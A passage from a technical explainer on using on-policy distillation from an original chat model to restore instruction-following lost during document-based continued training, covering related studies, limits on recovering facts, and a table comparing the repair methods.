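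The repair takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning. The teacher only has to process each answer once, which is much faster than writing it, and training can start before an answer is complete. The same request can also be reused many times. In a separate mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step, and it nearly matched its teacher on a competition test. General chat behaviour is more varied, so it presumably needs more requests.

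These results don't show that a repair could replace mixing. Thinking Machines did not report repairing the model trained on documents alone, which scored 45% on IFEval and would start much further from the teacher. If the repair brought that score close to 85% without reducing the model's knowledge, developers could leave chats out of document training.

### Has the repair worked elsewhere?

Other developers have since used the same idea after specialised training. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) reports that an e-commerce search model got noticeably worse at instruction following, reasoning and dialogue, even though its training had included a general language task. The researchers couldn't replay the original pre-training data because it was proprietary, so they used the original model as a teacher. They kept training on the e-commerce tasks while restoring the lost abilities, which should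 help protect the new learning.

*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) used 200,000 general questions to restore a Qwen3 model that had been trained to make recommendations. It reports that this closed most of the gap in general ability and kept the specialised performance. During the repair, however, the special tokens the model had learned for recommended items could become more and more probable until training collapsed. The developers fixed this by letting the model produce these tokens in its answers, so that training could penalise them.

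*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a round of training with a judge model improved the model's knowledge, code and reasoning but made it worse on six benchmarks. Distillation from the version before that round recovered 81% of the loss. The 29,988 requests used for distillation covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but the model also recovered between 74% and 99% of its lost ability to extract answers from a text.

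That is good evidence that a repair can spread to tasks it doesn't cover. But distillation pushes the model back towards the old one wherever the two differ. The researchers found that it also changed behaviour that needed no repair, although most of the earlier gains survived. None of these gains came from training on plain documents, so the 81% figure may not apply to an assistant trained that way.

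A falling distillation loss doesn't guarantee a better assistant. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports two attempts to improve the instruction following of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each with a different teacher. They showed that a model can move closer to its teacher on this measure without following instructions better. Each teacher was tried in only one run, and the runs taught a new ability, which is probably harder than restoring an old one. A developer should still use IFEval and similar tests to check whether instruction following has been restored.

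A teacher model can also give poor guidance on answers it would never have written. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this among known causes of failure, along with mismatched tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If the teacher is the original model, it normally has the same tokenizer as the student. But if document training has damaged the student so badly that it produces random text, the original model's guidance on how to continue that text may be of little use. This is another reason to mix some chats into the document training first.

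### Can distillation bring back facts?

Reverse KL works on answers that the damaged model already gives some of the time, so a model that never produces a fact never gets a positive score for it. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) shows this with a small Qwen3 model that had to recall memorised numbers and combine them in steps. The student learned the step-by-step format perfectly from its teacher but got most of the numbers wrong, for example giving 0135 instead of 8135. With forward KL, it learned the numbers too.

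For a chat model, distillation should therefore be better at restoring habits, such as stopping and keeping to a format, than facts that are truly gone. It may work better for facts that the model still holds but no longer recalls, because these may turn up in some of its answers. The same limitation may help protect the new knowledge, because distillation can't pass on the original model's ignorance of the company's documents very effectively if the general requests never lead to answers about the company.

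The answers may not have to come from the damaged model. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used larger Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to teach smaller ones to reason, separately varying the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The learning rate determined how much the students forgot, and the source of the answers did not necessarily play a central role. Forward KL worked well with answers from either teacher or student, while reverse KL worked better with the student's own.

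This partly conflicts with the experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, who attributed the low forgetting in reinforcement learning to fresh answers. Those experiments changed both the training method and the answers. Piskorz and colleagues changed one thing at a time, but they studied forgetting caused by distillation itself, so they didn't test which kind of distillation best repairs earlier damage. A useful experiment would compare on-policy distillation with a simpler repair that matches the original model's full probabilities on saved answers at a low learning rate.

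Some developers try to preserve the chat model's behaviour during fine-tuning. *RAFT* (2026) uses the original chat model as a teacher while a student model learns a specialised subject. The student answers each training question, and the teacher scores that answer with a reference answer in its context, so that its guidance fits the new material. This works for question-and-answer data. A developer with plain documents would have to alternate between batches of documents and chat requests, and generate new answers throughout the run.

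### What each method needs

The last column of the table says whether a method can replace mixing in instruction data or is better used with it.

| Method | What it needs besides the documents | Relation to mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents first, then instruction tuning | Base weights and good instruction data, ideally the original data | Replaces it |
| Mix-CPT | Base weights, public instruction and preference data, and the original base model as a teacher | Includes it |
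| Weight addition | Weights of the original base and chat models | Replaces it |
| Instruction data in pre-training | Control of pre-training and the instruction data | Adds to it |
| Documents in pre-training | Control of pre-training | Reduces the need for it |
| LoRA | Only the chat model | Adds to it |
| Merging | Weights of the original chat model | Adds to it |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Adds to it |
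| On-policy distillation | General requests and the original chat model as a teacher | Adds to it, and might replace it |
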